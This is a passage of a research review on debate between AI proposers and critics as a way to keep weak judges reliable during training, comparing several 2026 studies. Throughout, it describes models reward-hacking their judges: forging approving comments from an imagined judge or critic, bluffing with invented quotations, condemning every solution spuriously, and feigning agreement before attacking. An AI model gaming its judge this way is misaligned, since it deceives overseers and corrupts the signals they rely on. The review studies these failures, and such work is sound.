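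This makes the result weaker evidence against the game between a proposer and a critic, where the critic responds to a specific answer from the start. The result does count against long exchanges, at least for models that haven't been trained to use them. Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters and leave open whether rebuttals are useful during training.

### Which limits later work has removed

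Three features of Arnesen and colleagues' experiment make it hard to generalise from. Hiding the story gave the debaters more information than the judge, but it did not make them better at reasoning. In fact, the judge was a far more capable model than the debaters. The researchers assigned the sides, so training could improve only the arguments. And all the questions were about short stories. Several other studies have dropped one or more of these restrictions:

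| Study | Were the debaters trained to win? | Could the judge see everything? | Who chose the answers? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes | No | Researchers | Reading |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | No | On six of nine tasks | Researchers, or one debater | Nine varied tasks |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | Yes | Proposer | Programming, logic |
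| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Proposer | Mathematics |

Elasky and colleagues paired each judge with a stronger debater. In one pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. In three of five pairs, adding a critic clearly made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. A proposer needs the judge to make this distinction if it is to gain from being right. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. With only five pairs, the researchers can't be sure that these two factors determine when a critic helps.

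People may respond to debates differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In the basic debate experiment, each person answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above guessing. It started low partly because the experiment was designed so that about half of the participants would begin with a false belief about the topic. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

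The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may be due to chance. These judges started much higher than the people did, so they had less room to improve and could lose more accuracy. The researchers assigned the sides and did not train the debaters, so the experiment can't show how well people would resist a model that had practised persuading them.

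Kenton and colleagues removed all three restrictions in their training experiment on mathematics problems. They say an important next step is to study tasks that no program can check.

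## Does an opponent stop the proposer from fooling the judge?

In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a proposer trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic got better at mathematics at first and then got worse, even though its reward kept rising. With a critic, the proposer's accuracy rose slightly higher and stayed there. The result depends on a strict word limit for the critic, because without one the critic learned to fool the judge instead.

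### Four versions of the training

All the runs started from the same model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Half of them served for training and half for validation. The versions differed in who spoke and where the reward came from:

| Version | Turns | Source of the reward |
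|---|---|---|
| Single-player baseline (A) | Solution | Judge |
| Debate (AB) | Solution, critique | Judge |
| Debate with rebuttal (ABA) | Solution, critique, rebuttal | Judge |
| RLVR | Solution | Comparison with the known answer |

The judge, a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided only whether the proposer's final answer was correct. In the main runs, it could reason at length first. Its instructions were to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that used an advanced result without proving it. The baseline judge's prompt still described a debate between Alice and a critic, Bob. According to the prompt, Bob was absent but would win if Alice's answer was wrong.

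### Measuring whether the judge can tell right from wrong

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines four counts. TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts and TN the number it rejects. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

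Here is an invented example with 100 answers, of which 70 are correct:

| | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 63 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 81% | 0.53 |
| After hacking | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 72% | 0.20 |

The first coefficient is (63 × 18 − 12 × 7)/√(75 × 70 × 30 × 25) = 1,050/1,984 = 0.53. After hacking, the proposer wins 96 verdicts instead of 75 but gets no more answers right. Judge accuracy falls by nine points to 72%, which may still look acceptable but is only two points above the 70% that a judge would score by accepting everything.

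The coefficient is closely related to the gap between a and f, the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) rewrites the formula in a way that amounts to

MCC = (a − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))),

where p is the proposer's accuracy and q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. In the example, a − f drops from 50 percentage points to about 9, roughly a sixth of its former size, while the MCC keeps more than a third of its value. The square root makes up part of the loss because it grows as q approaches 1. The paper criticises the coefficient for this, since it favours whichever classifier makes more lopsided decisions. When a judge comes to accept nearly everything, the MCC therefore understates how much of the proposer's incentive has gone.

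A fall in the MCC doesn't always mean the proposer is exploiting the judge. When a proposer stops making obvious mistakes, only subtle ones remain, and these are harder to catch. Kenton and colleagues count any fall as reward hacking, so it helps to look at accuracy as well. If reward rises while accuracy drops, better mathematics can't explain the higher reward.

### A small gain at the peak and a larger one afterwards

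In the baseline, the proposer learned to fool the judge. Its reward rose while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and accuracy on the validation problems peaked early and then declined. In debate, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and didn't collapse.

| Version | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | 72.6% |
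| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate's peak is 2.11 percentage points above the baseline's, and RLVR's is 4.67 points above it. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and RLVR. They call the gain modest and consider the lack of a later decline more important in practice, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training the baseline.

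This advantage shrinks if the developer can label even a small sample. With 400 labelled problems, a measured accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. That is precise enough to detect a large fall in accuracy, though not to find the exact peak, and a baseline whose training stopped near its peak would be only about two points behind debate. The case for debate is strongest where nobody can reliably label a few hundred answers.

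Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate peaks higher. They suspect the judge's verdicts stay informative for longer, so the proposer keeps learning mathematics instead of persuasion. They also can't explain why debate levels off below RLVR.

### What the players learned to write

The baseline proposer learned to add comments approving its own solution, written as if by the judge or the missing critic. About 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so the change must have come from the solutions it read.

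Late in debate training, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the other habits did not appear, possibly because a real critique follows the solution and makes an invented critic who finds no fault less convincing. If so, some of the baseline's habits may come from its prompt, which mentioned a critic who never spoke. Without that prompt, the baseline might have found other ways to fool the judge.

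The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. These quibbles won some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. Critics prompted to be honest brokers ended up behaving just like critics prompted to make the strongest case against every solution.

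One transcript shows a critic helping the judge. The problem involves three positive numbers x, y and z. It fixes the sum of two expressions at 8 and asks for the smallest possible value of their product:

(x/y + y/z + z/x) + (y/x + z/y + x/z) = 8.

If E is the first bracket, the product is E(8 − E), which gets smaller as E moves away from 4. The proposer treated x/y, y/z and z/x as the three roots of a cubic. It calculated that the cubic's derivative has real roots only if E is at least about 3.62, and used that value to get an answer of about 15.86. But a cubic can have fewer than three real roots even when its derivative has real roots. The critic objected that at E = 3.62 the cubic has only one real root, so no positive x, y and z can produce that value of E. The judge checked the objection and ruled against the proposer. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so the proposer's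 answer was less than 1% too low and could easily have passed without the objection.

In another transcript, the proposer correctly found both values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of applying the condition for such a sequence inconsistently, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the complaint. Debate needs a judge that accepts real flaws and rejects invented ones, as the judge did in these two cases. But these examples were selected, so they don't show how often the judge got it right.

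### When the judge can hardly solve the problems

To make the judge depend more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues switched off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. The baseline proposer learned to fool this judge very quickly. Adding a critic kept the MCC and the proposer's accuracy up for longer, and adding both a critic and a rebuttal worked best. Preliminary runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

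The proposer reached almost the same accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) started lower but fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast the MCC falls may matter more than how high it is. This fits the condition that a must exceed f, which holds whether the gap between them is small or large.

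The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy. The critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold or capital letters. The real errors it found were nearly all copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed when there was no rebuttal. In the three-turn game, the proposer responded with bold text, capitals and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The rebuttal might have helped because the proposer could easily expose a made-up quotation by pointing to the real text, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

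The paper's abstract claims more generally that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Weakening the judge can't establish this, because it both lowers the judge's ability and widens the gap between the judge and the model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the two effects. It trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school arithmetic problems without an opponent. Frozen judges of various sizes read each solution and labeled its answer correct or incorrect.

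Training fooled a three-billion-parameter judge paired with a 0.5-billion model about 3.5 times sooner than a seven-billion judge paired with a 1.5-billion model. The smaller judge had the larger advantage over its model, so the size of that advantage doesn't explain the difference in speed. Across twelve pairings of model and judge, judges that were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were eventually hacked more severely. Late in training, a 1.5-billion judge accepted 99% of the 0.5-billion model's wrong answers, while a seven-billion judge from the same family accepted 47%.

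Wang warns that twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap with confidence. Only one of the judges was smaller than the model it judged, so the study offers little evidence about the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues. It does show that a judge far larger than the proposer can still be fooled. The accepted errors also looked ordinary, which makes them harder to notice in a transcript than impersonation. The seven-billion-parameter judge accepted one fluent solution that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then added them up to 31 instead of 41.

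### Players told to mislead

Some runs began with a proposer instructed to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Early on it followed these instructions, often clumsily. One problem asked for the smallest whole number n such that n and its second to eighth roots are all different when rounded down. The correct answer is 4,096, but the proposer tried five cases, found that its method failed in every one, and answered 1,024 anyway. The judge wrote several pages in reply and at one point stated that 1,024 was the known answer. It then worked out that the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2, and rejected the solution.

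This transcript also shows a weakness of the experiment. The proposer's reasoning plainly didn't support its answer, but the judge had to rule on the answer alone, and bad reasoning can lead to a correct number. Even after finding a flaw, the judge may therefore have to solve the whole problem itself. Kenton and colleagues say this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only has to check one small point.

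With further training, the proposer ignored its instructions and solved the problems. With or without a critic, its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs, so the judge's rewards were enough to override the prompt. The critic again kept the judge reliable for longer. Without a critic, a proposer facing the weakened judge spent about 20% of the run learning to ignore the prompt. It then learned to fool the judge, though more slowly than a proposer with normal instructions.

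In one set-up with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. Many of this critic's bluffs earned reward, so training didn't remove them, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer's peak accuracy was still roughly the same as in ordinary debate.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test. The instruction produces wrong answers from the start, and the judge penalises many of them, so training has something to correct. A model with a hidden aim could instead answer correctly throughout training, earn full reward and keep its aim. The researchers leave such learned misalignment to future work.

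### A critic that knows the answer

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main runs. To test whether a critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues trained two more on solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time using the answer key. One earned reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right. The other earned reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to support correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones.

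The first learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including ones it hadn't trained on, while the second improved only slowly. Both started from the same model, so getting the judge to respond to the truth seems harder than recognising errors. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too noisy for the critic to learn much from, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. They warn that the two rewards aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ.

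If the judge relies on its own calculations and rarely changes its verdict, a stronger critic would do little to improve training. This could also protect the proposer, because false objections would be less likely to sway the judge. Ordinary debate also doesn't reward the critic for supporting a correct solution, so the critic gets no practice at reassuring the judge, which is half of its task.

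### Why tricks carry over to new problems

A model usually earns more reward on the problems it trains on than on new ones. This difference was large in RLVR and much smaller when a judge supplied the reward. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the runs with only 20% of the training problems, the difference grew a lot for RLVR but only a little for the baseline.

Their explanation is that mathematical skill is often specific to one kind of question, while a judge's mistakes may be the same across problems. For example, a method for counting typing orders doesn't help with a problem about logarithms, but a confident note that the critic found no errors can be added to any solution. Learning to convince and fool a judge would then generalise more easily than learning mathematics. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the proposer a habit that spreads to all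 the others.

This also means that a developer shouldn't take similar rewards on old and new problems as a sign of healthy training, since here the rewards may be similar only because the tricks carry over. But the evidence is indirect. A model that sees the same problems many times can memorise their answers, which would widen the difference in RLVR regardless of what happens with a judge. Using fewer problems would make memorising easier. In the main text, Kenton and colleagues say they don't yet understand the difference and are investigating it.

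### Can the baseline be fixed without an opponent?

An opponent is worth adding only if simpler remedies fail. Kenton and colleagues tried two. In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the one it judged better got a reward of 1 while the other got 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge recognize a wrong one. Instead, the proposer learned to fool the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on factors other than correctness. When both solutions are correct or both are wrong, only those other factors can decide the winner.

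The second remedy was to make the proposer write in numbered steps of limited length, which the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and later fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The failure suggests that limiting length isn't enough by itself to keep the judge reliable, which matters for debate because the critic there also wrote under a length limit. Early debates that allowed a draw, or used a critic that didn't train, did no better than the baseline either.

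Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post about the experiment that a proposer trained alone learned to fool the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that strong enough training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will have the same result unless something is added to prevent it.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained without an opponent and did not fool the judge. The judge was frozen and gave each answer a probability of being correct. The researchers had calibrated it beforehand on answers from four other models, so that its probabilities matched how often answers were right. Over 25,600 answers, the average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. The judge's probabilities were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for a judge of a different design built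 on the same model and calibrated on the same answers.

With longer training, the proposer might still have learned to fool this judge. But Wang's runs produced 64 answers per step, and the weakest judges accepted most wrong answers after about 20 steps, or roughly 1,300 answers. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a better judge can delay hacking considerably without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues didn't use this kind of judge, so their results don't show whether debate would still help it much.

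### How secure is the comparison?

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They calculated this by treating each answer as an independent trial, which they acknowledge is wrong when the model answers the same problem several times. If a problem is hard, all of the attempts are likely to fail together, so ten attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of ten problems. If accounting for this doubled the standard errors, the same two peaks would give a probability of about 93%.

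The small number of training runs is a more serious limitation. The baseline had three runs with different random seeds. Debate had four, with critic word limits of 50, 100 and 150 and one changed prompt, and the researchers pooled them. They say the four behaved similarly and varied about as much as the baseline runs. But even if all four debate runs beat all three baseline runs, this would happen by chance once in 35 times if debate made no difference.

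The 45% is particularly uncertain because RLVR had only one run. If the published error estimates are right, the share recovered could plausibly be from about 17% to 74%, and this range leaves out the variation between training runs. Measuring each run by its best stretch may also favour debate slightly, because a run that stays on a plateau has more chances to produce a lucky stretch than one that peaks briefly.

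None of this casts much doubt on the baseline's later decline, which doesn't depend on a difference of two points. Training speed is a bigger concern. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained solutions. If a model changes roughly in proportion to its learning rate, the debaters had changed about as much by the end of training as the baseline had a quarter of the way through. Some of debate's stability could therefore come from slower training, and the debaters might still learn to hack the judge if trained for longer. A baseline trained at the lower rate would help to settle this, but the three baseline runs differ only in their seeds.

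Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Debate reached an accuracy that the baseline never reached, so its proposer wasn't just following the same path more slowly. In matches between checkpoints, both players also stopped improving well before the end of the run, whereas a slower baseline should have kept getting better at winning.

### The word limit

The most important qualification is that the critic was limited. In preliminary runs without those limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. An opponent alone therefore didn't protect the training, because the critic fooled the judge instead of the proposer doing so. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers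 restrict the players. Carro and colleagues credit the experiment with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF, but they too regard judge exploitation as an unsolved problem.

Kenton and colleagues fixed this by telling the critic its word limit and subtracting reward in proportion to any excess. The limit didn't apply to the critic's private reasoning. Accuracy stayed stable with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. They tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so it isn't clear how far the limit can be raised before training fails.

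The limit can also keep the critic from explaining an error fully. A critic can point out in a hundred words that a cubic has only one real root, but that may not be enough to explain a subtle error in a long proof to a judge that couldn't have found it alone. On a large program or a research report, the critic might need pages. Longer critiques would be most useful on these tasks, but the judge is also least able to check them there.

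A developer without an answer key could still notice the kind of failure seen in the preliminary runs, because the rewards would show the critic winning almost every debate. The developer could then tighten the limit until the game looked balanced. But a balanced game wouldn't show that the judge was accurate, because a critic could win half of its debates with objections that work equally well against right and wrong solutions.

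## Does the critic need training, and what does it learn?

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training the critic took up half of every batch, and they had to restrict the critic's speeches because it learned to fool the judge. A frozen critic, which keeps its original weights while the proposer trains, would avoid both problems. But the proposer could then learn which mistakes this critic misses, just as it learns which ones the judge misses. Experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether a frozen critic is good enough.

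### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Wells and colleagues trained the proposer and the critic by self-play on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, using only the two hardest of its five levels. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model. In the shorter version of the game, the judge decided after one solution and one critique. In the longer version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic responded before the judge decided. For comparison, they trained one proposer on the known answers (RLVR), which they expected to do best, and one on the judge's verdicts with no critic, which they expected to do worst.

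With the Llama judge, the results followed that order. Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run, and both versions of debate ended between the single-player baseline and RLVR. With the Qwen judge, the runs were hard to tell apart. When training began, that judge could already sort right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so the baseline had a reliable reward and a critic could add little.

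Judge accuracy, by contrast, fell sharply after the first 50 training steps in the longer game with the Llama judge, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also became less accurate, but more slowly and by a smaller amount. The proposer still kept improving, which is possible as long as the judge is more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one.

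The transcripts show that the critic did this by learning to condemn nearly every solution in harsh, emotional language, for example by saying that it was incomplete or fell short of a full proof. Problems in MATH ask for an answer, not a proof, so the critic can make this complaint about almost any solution without finding a mistake. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques.

In the longer game, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, let the proposer reply, and then declare the solution wrong in its final speech. Wells and colleagues call this back-stabbing. The proposer has nothing to rebut when it replies, and it has no chance to answer the later attack.

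### Are the rules to blame, or the easy problems?

Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules of the game. The critic gains only when the judge rejects a solution, nothing rewards it for honesty, and it speaks last in both versions. Because they saw the same behaviour with both judges, they expect it with other models and tasks.

They also distinguish what sets a model's starting behaviour, such as its prompt, from the rules that determine how training changes it. They suspect that the prompt's effect may wear off in long training runs. This happened to the critics that Kenton and colleagues instructed to be honest brokers, which ended up quibbling like the rest.

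Kenton and colleagues raise a different problem with the study. They say the starting model could already solve most of these problems and judge most of the answers, and they think Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason. They think a more realistic test would use a model that has to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

Easy problems push a critic towards bluffing. Suppose 90% of solutions are correct. A critic that exposes every wrong solution and does not attack the correct ones wins 10% of its debates. If it also persuades the judge to reject a fifth of the correct solutions, it wins 28%. When only 60% of solutions are correct, the same bluffing raises its win rate from 40% to 52%. Scoring each critique against the average reward from eight debates on the same question, as Wells and colleagues did, adds to this pressure. If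 all eight solutions are correct, the critiques with above-average rewards are the ones that misled the judge most.

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, but the critic they trained also demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" and "irrefutable" flaws. Their word limit didn't stop these demands, but it kept them from ruining the proposer's training.

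Wells and colleagues suggest two changes to the rules. The first is a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. If the judge decides whether the proposer has shown this, though, the penalty depends on the same judge that the critic has learned to fool. The second is to have both players write their final statements at the same time, which would stop the critic from tailoring its last speech to the proposer's. It wouldn't stop back-stabbing, because the proposer would still write its final statement without knowing that an attack was coming. Forbidding new objections in the last turn would address that more directly. Wells and colleagues don't know whether such patches can make the game robust or whether subtler failures will keep replacing the ones they fix.

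The study's evidence that debate improves the proposer is tentative. The published curves come from a single random seed, although the researchers say other experiments gave consistent results. They spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the baseline, and they didn't separately test the effect of a note about seeking the truth in the debaters' prompts. They also didn't run debate with an untrained critic, so the gain over the baseline may come from having any critic, trained or not. The evidence of judge hacking is stronger, because the hacking appeared with both judges and is plain in the transcripts.

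### Imitating training with a tree of debates

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, used best-of-N sampling to study the critic's contribution without training any models. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, this takes more than 52,000 model calls and costs about $500 per question. The judge answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct, and its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

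This produces a tree of finished debates, which the researchers can then reuse to simulate players of any strength. To simulate a stronger proposer, they calculate what would happen if it drew n solutions at random from the pool and kept the best. If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance of ending up with the solution of rank i is

(i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks higher than i, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks lower. A stronger critic works the same way with the ranking reversed, since it selects for low judge scores. The calculation starts with the critic: each solution's value is the judge's average score after the critic selects, and the proposer then selects among solutions by that value.

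Here is an invented example with three solutions and two critiques of each:

| Solution | Judge's score with no critic | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Value with an ordinary critic | Value with a best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| B (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| C (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

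An ordinary critic uses each critique half the time, so the value is a simple average. A best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging critique three times out of four, so B's value is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.325.

A better critic helps the proposer only when it changes how correct solutions rank against wrong ones. If the proposer picks the best of two, the formula gives it the top-ranked solution 5/9 of the time, the middle one 3/9 and the bottom one 1/9. With no critic, the correct solution, A, ranks last, so proposer accuracy is 11%, worse than the 33% it would get by choosing at random. An ordinary critic moves A to the top and raises accuracy to 56%. The stronger critic lowers every score and pushes B below C, but accuracy stays at 56% because A is still on top.

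### A stronger critic made no measurable difference

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a much weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge. The 28 questions came from three collections: LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, where the model has to work out the rule behind some coloured grids; and miniF2F, where it has to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 could solve sometimes, but at most 60% of the time.

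Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, with the same selection, the proposer won more often but was right less often, so even this mild optimisation was enough to exploit the judge.

Adding an ordinary critic countered the problem. On LiveCodeBench and miniF2F, the proposer's win rate fell and its accuracy rose. But letting the critic choose its most damaging critique made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three collections. Arcadia Alignment saw the same pattern with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen with much less filtering for difficulty.

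A rebuttal helped on the programming problems and grid puzzles. On miniF2F, it raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. The researchers don't explain why. Perhaps it's because a Lean proof often depends on whether the library contains a lemma under a particular name. A proposer told never to concede can insist that it does, and the judge can't look it up.

More debate also means more text, so part of the benefit could come from using more computation on each question. To check this, the researchers gave a lone proposer as many thinking tokens as the longest debates used. Debate was still better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking helped more on miniF2F. On the programming problems, they also let the judge reason before answering, which raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little.

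The finding that a stronger critic adds nothing is tentative. Heavier selection by the critic makes the estimate noisier, because the result then depends on a few extreme critiques. On the programming problems with a rebuttal, a stronger critic seemed to help a little once the proposer was also strong, but the difference could have been sampling noise. The researchers say their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. On LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, the ordinary critic and rebuttal also brought the proposer close to the highest accuracy it could reach, so a stronger critic had little room to improve it.

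A follow-up analysis in the comments points to another possibility. Averaging the judge's scores over several critiques of the same solution had a large effect, while picking out the most damaging critique had very little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. A single critique may be strong or weak by chance, so the average shows more reliably how well a solution stands up to criticism.

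### What made a critique more damaging

A stronger critic did help on five of the ten individual programming problems. According to Arcadia Alignment, the better critiques on those five identified an input on which the program fails.

The program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) because it matched the sample answer of 20 for N = M = 2. The weaker critique tried N = 2 and M = 1 and worked out that the right answer was 6, which the formula also gives. It could then only argue that the formula must fail for other values, and the judge gave the solution a 0.59 probability of being correct. The stronger critique tried the same values but claimed that the right answer was 4, and the judge's score dropped to zero.

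The right answer is 5. The first move reaches one end, the second returns to the centre, and from there it takes three more moves on average to reach the other end. The stronger critique therefore found an input that proves the formula wrong, but the figure it gave was also wrong. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The critique persuaded a judge that could only answer with one word and so had no room to redo the calculation. A critic that had learned from this success to report mismatches confidently could also persuade the judge that a correct formula is wrong.

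On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find a counterexample, and selecting among its critiques made the proposer less accurate. In the sample critique, the critic claims to have a "concrete failing case", works through it, and concedes that the program gets it right. To save money, the researchers had switched off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic had to reason in front of the judge. They note that after a critic withdraws several objections, the judge tends to distrust the next one even if it is sound. A critic that could reason privately might gain more from optimisation, either by checking its objections or by preparing better bluffs.

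### When an untrained critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested untrained critics on many more problems and measured their effect on the judge. Their preprint covers 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds 700 to 750 mathematics problems for each pair of models.

They score the judge by macro-F1. For one kind of answer, say wrong ones, count the hits (wrong answers that the judge rejects), the misses (wrong answers that it accepts) and the false alarms (right answers that it rejects). Then

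F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for right answers and the F1 score for wrong ones. A judge that gives the same verdict every time scores poorly on it. For example, a judge that accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 to the grid puzzles would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

The table shows the judge's macro-F1 when it saw only the solution, when the proposer also defended the solution unopposed, and when it saw the solution with one critique:

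| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | With the proposer's defence | With one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 |
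| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues compare full debates with the proposer's unopposed defence and find that debate helped in five of the eight rows. But in mathematics the defence made every judge worse, because it led them to accept wrong solutions. The single-player baseline in the training experiments has no such defence, so the first column is the better comparison for training. Against that column, the gain for gpt-oss in mathematics disappears. A critique raised the score by 7 to 18 points in four rows and changed it by about two points or less in the other four.

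The size of the gains also depends on the prompt. For the stronger Qwen pair on programming problems, full debate beat the unopposed defence by 14.0 points with the main prompt and by 7.3 with a simpler one.

In the five pairs in the preprint by Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped only when it classified solutions more accurately than the judge did alone. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was slightly less accurate than the judge (gpt-oss) or less than one point more accurate (the weaker Qwen pair). Being better at checking solutions than at producing them wasn't enough, because this was true of all the debaters. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone, but classified solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time.

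The judge also had to check what the critic said. In a sample of correct verdicts, the researchers counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. When a critic took part, the judges that benefited from debate had done this in at least 91% of cases. The gpt-oss judge had done it in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The rate also fell for the judge in the weaker Qwen pair, but by less.

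The later post expresses less confidence that even the good judges were checking solutions for themselves. It reports the judge's recall, the share of answers of a given kind that it recognises, for the three programming pairs. For the stronger Qwen pair, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic being the better classifier and the judge "rubber stamping" its opinion, even though the prompt told the judge to verify the solution. The judge and critic in each pair also come from the same developer, so they may share blind spots that make the judge especially unlikely to notice the critic's mistakes.

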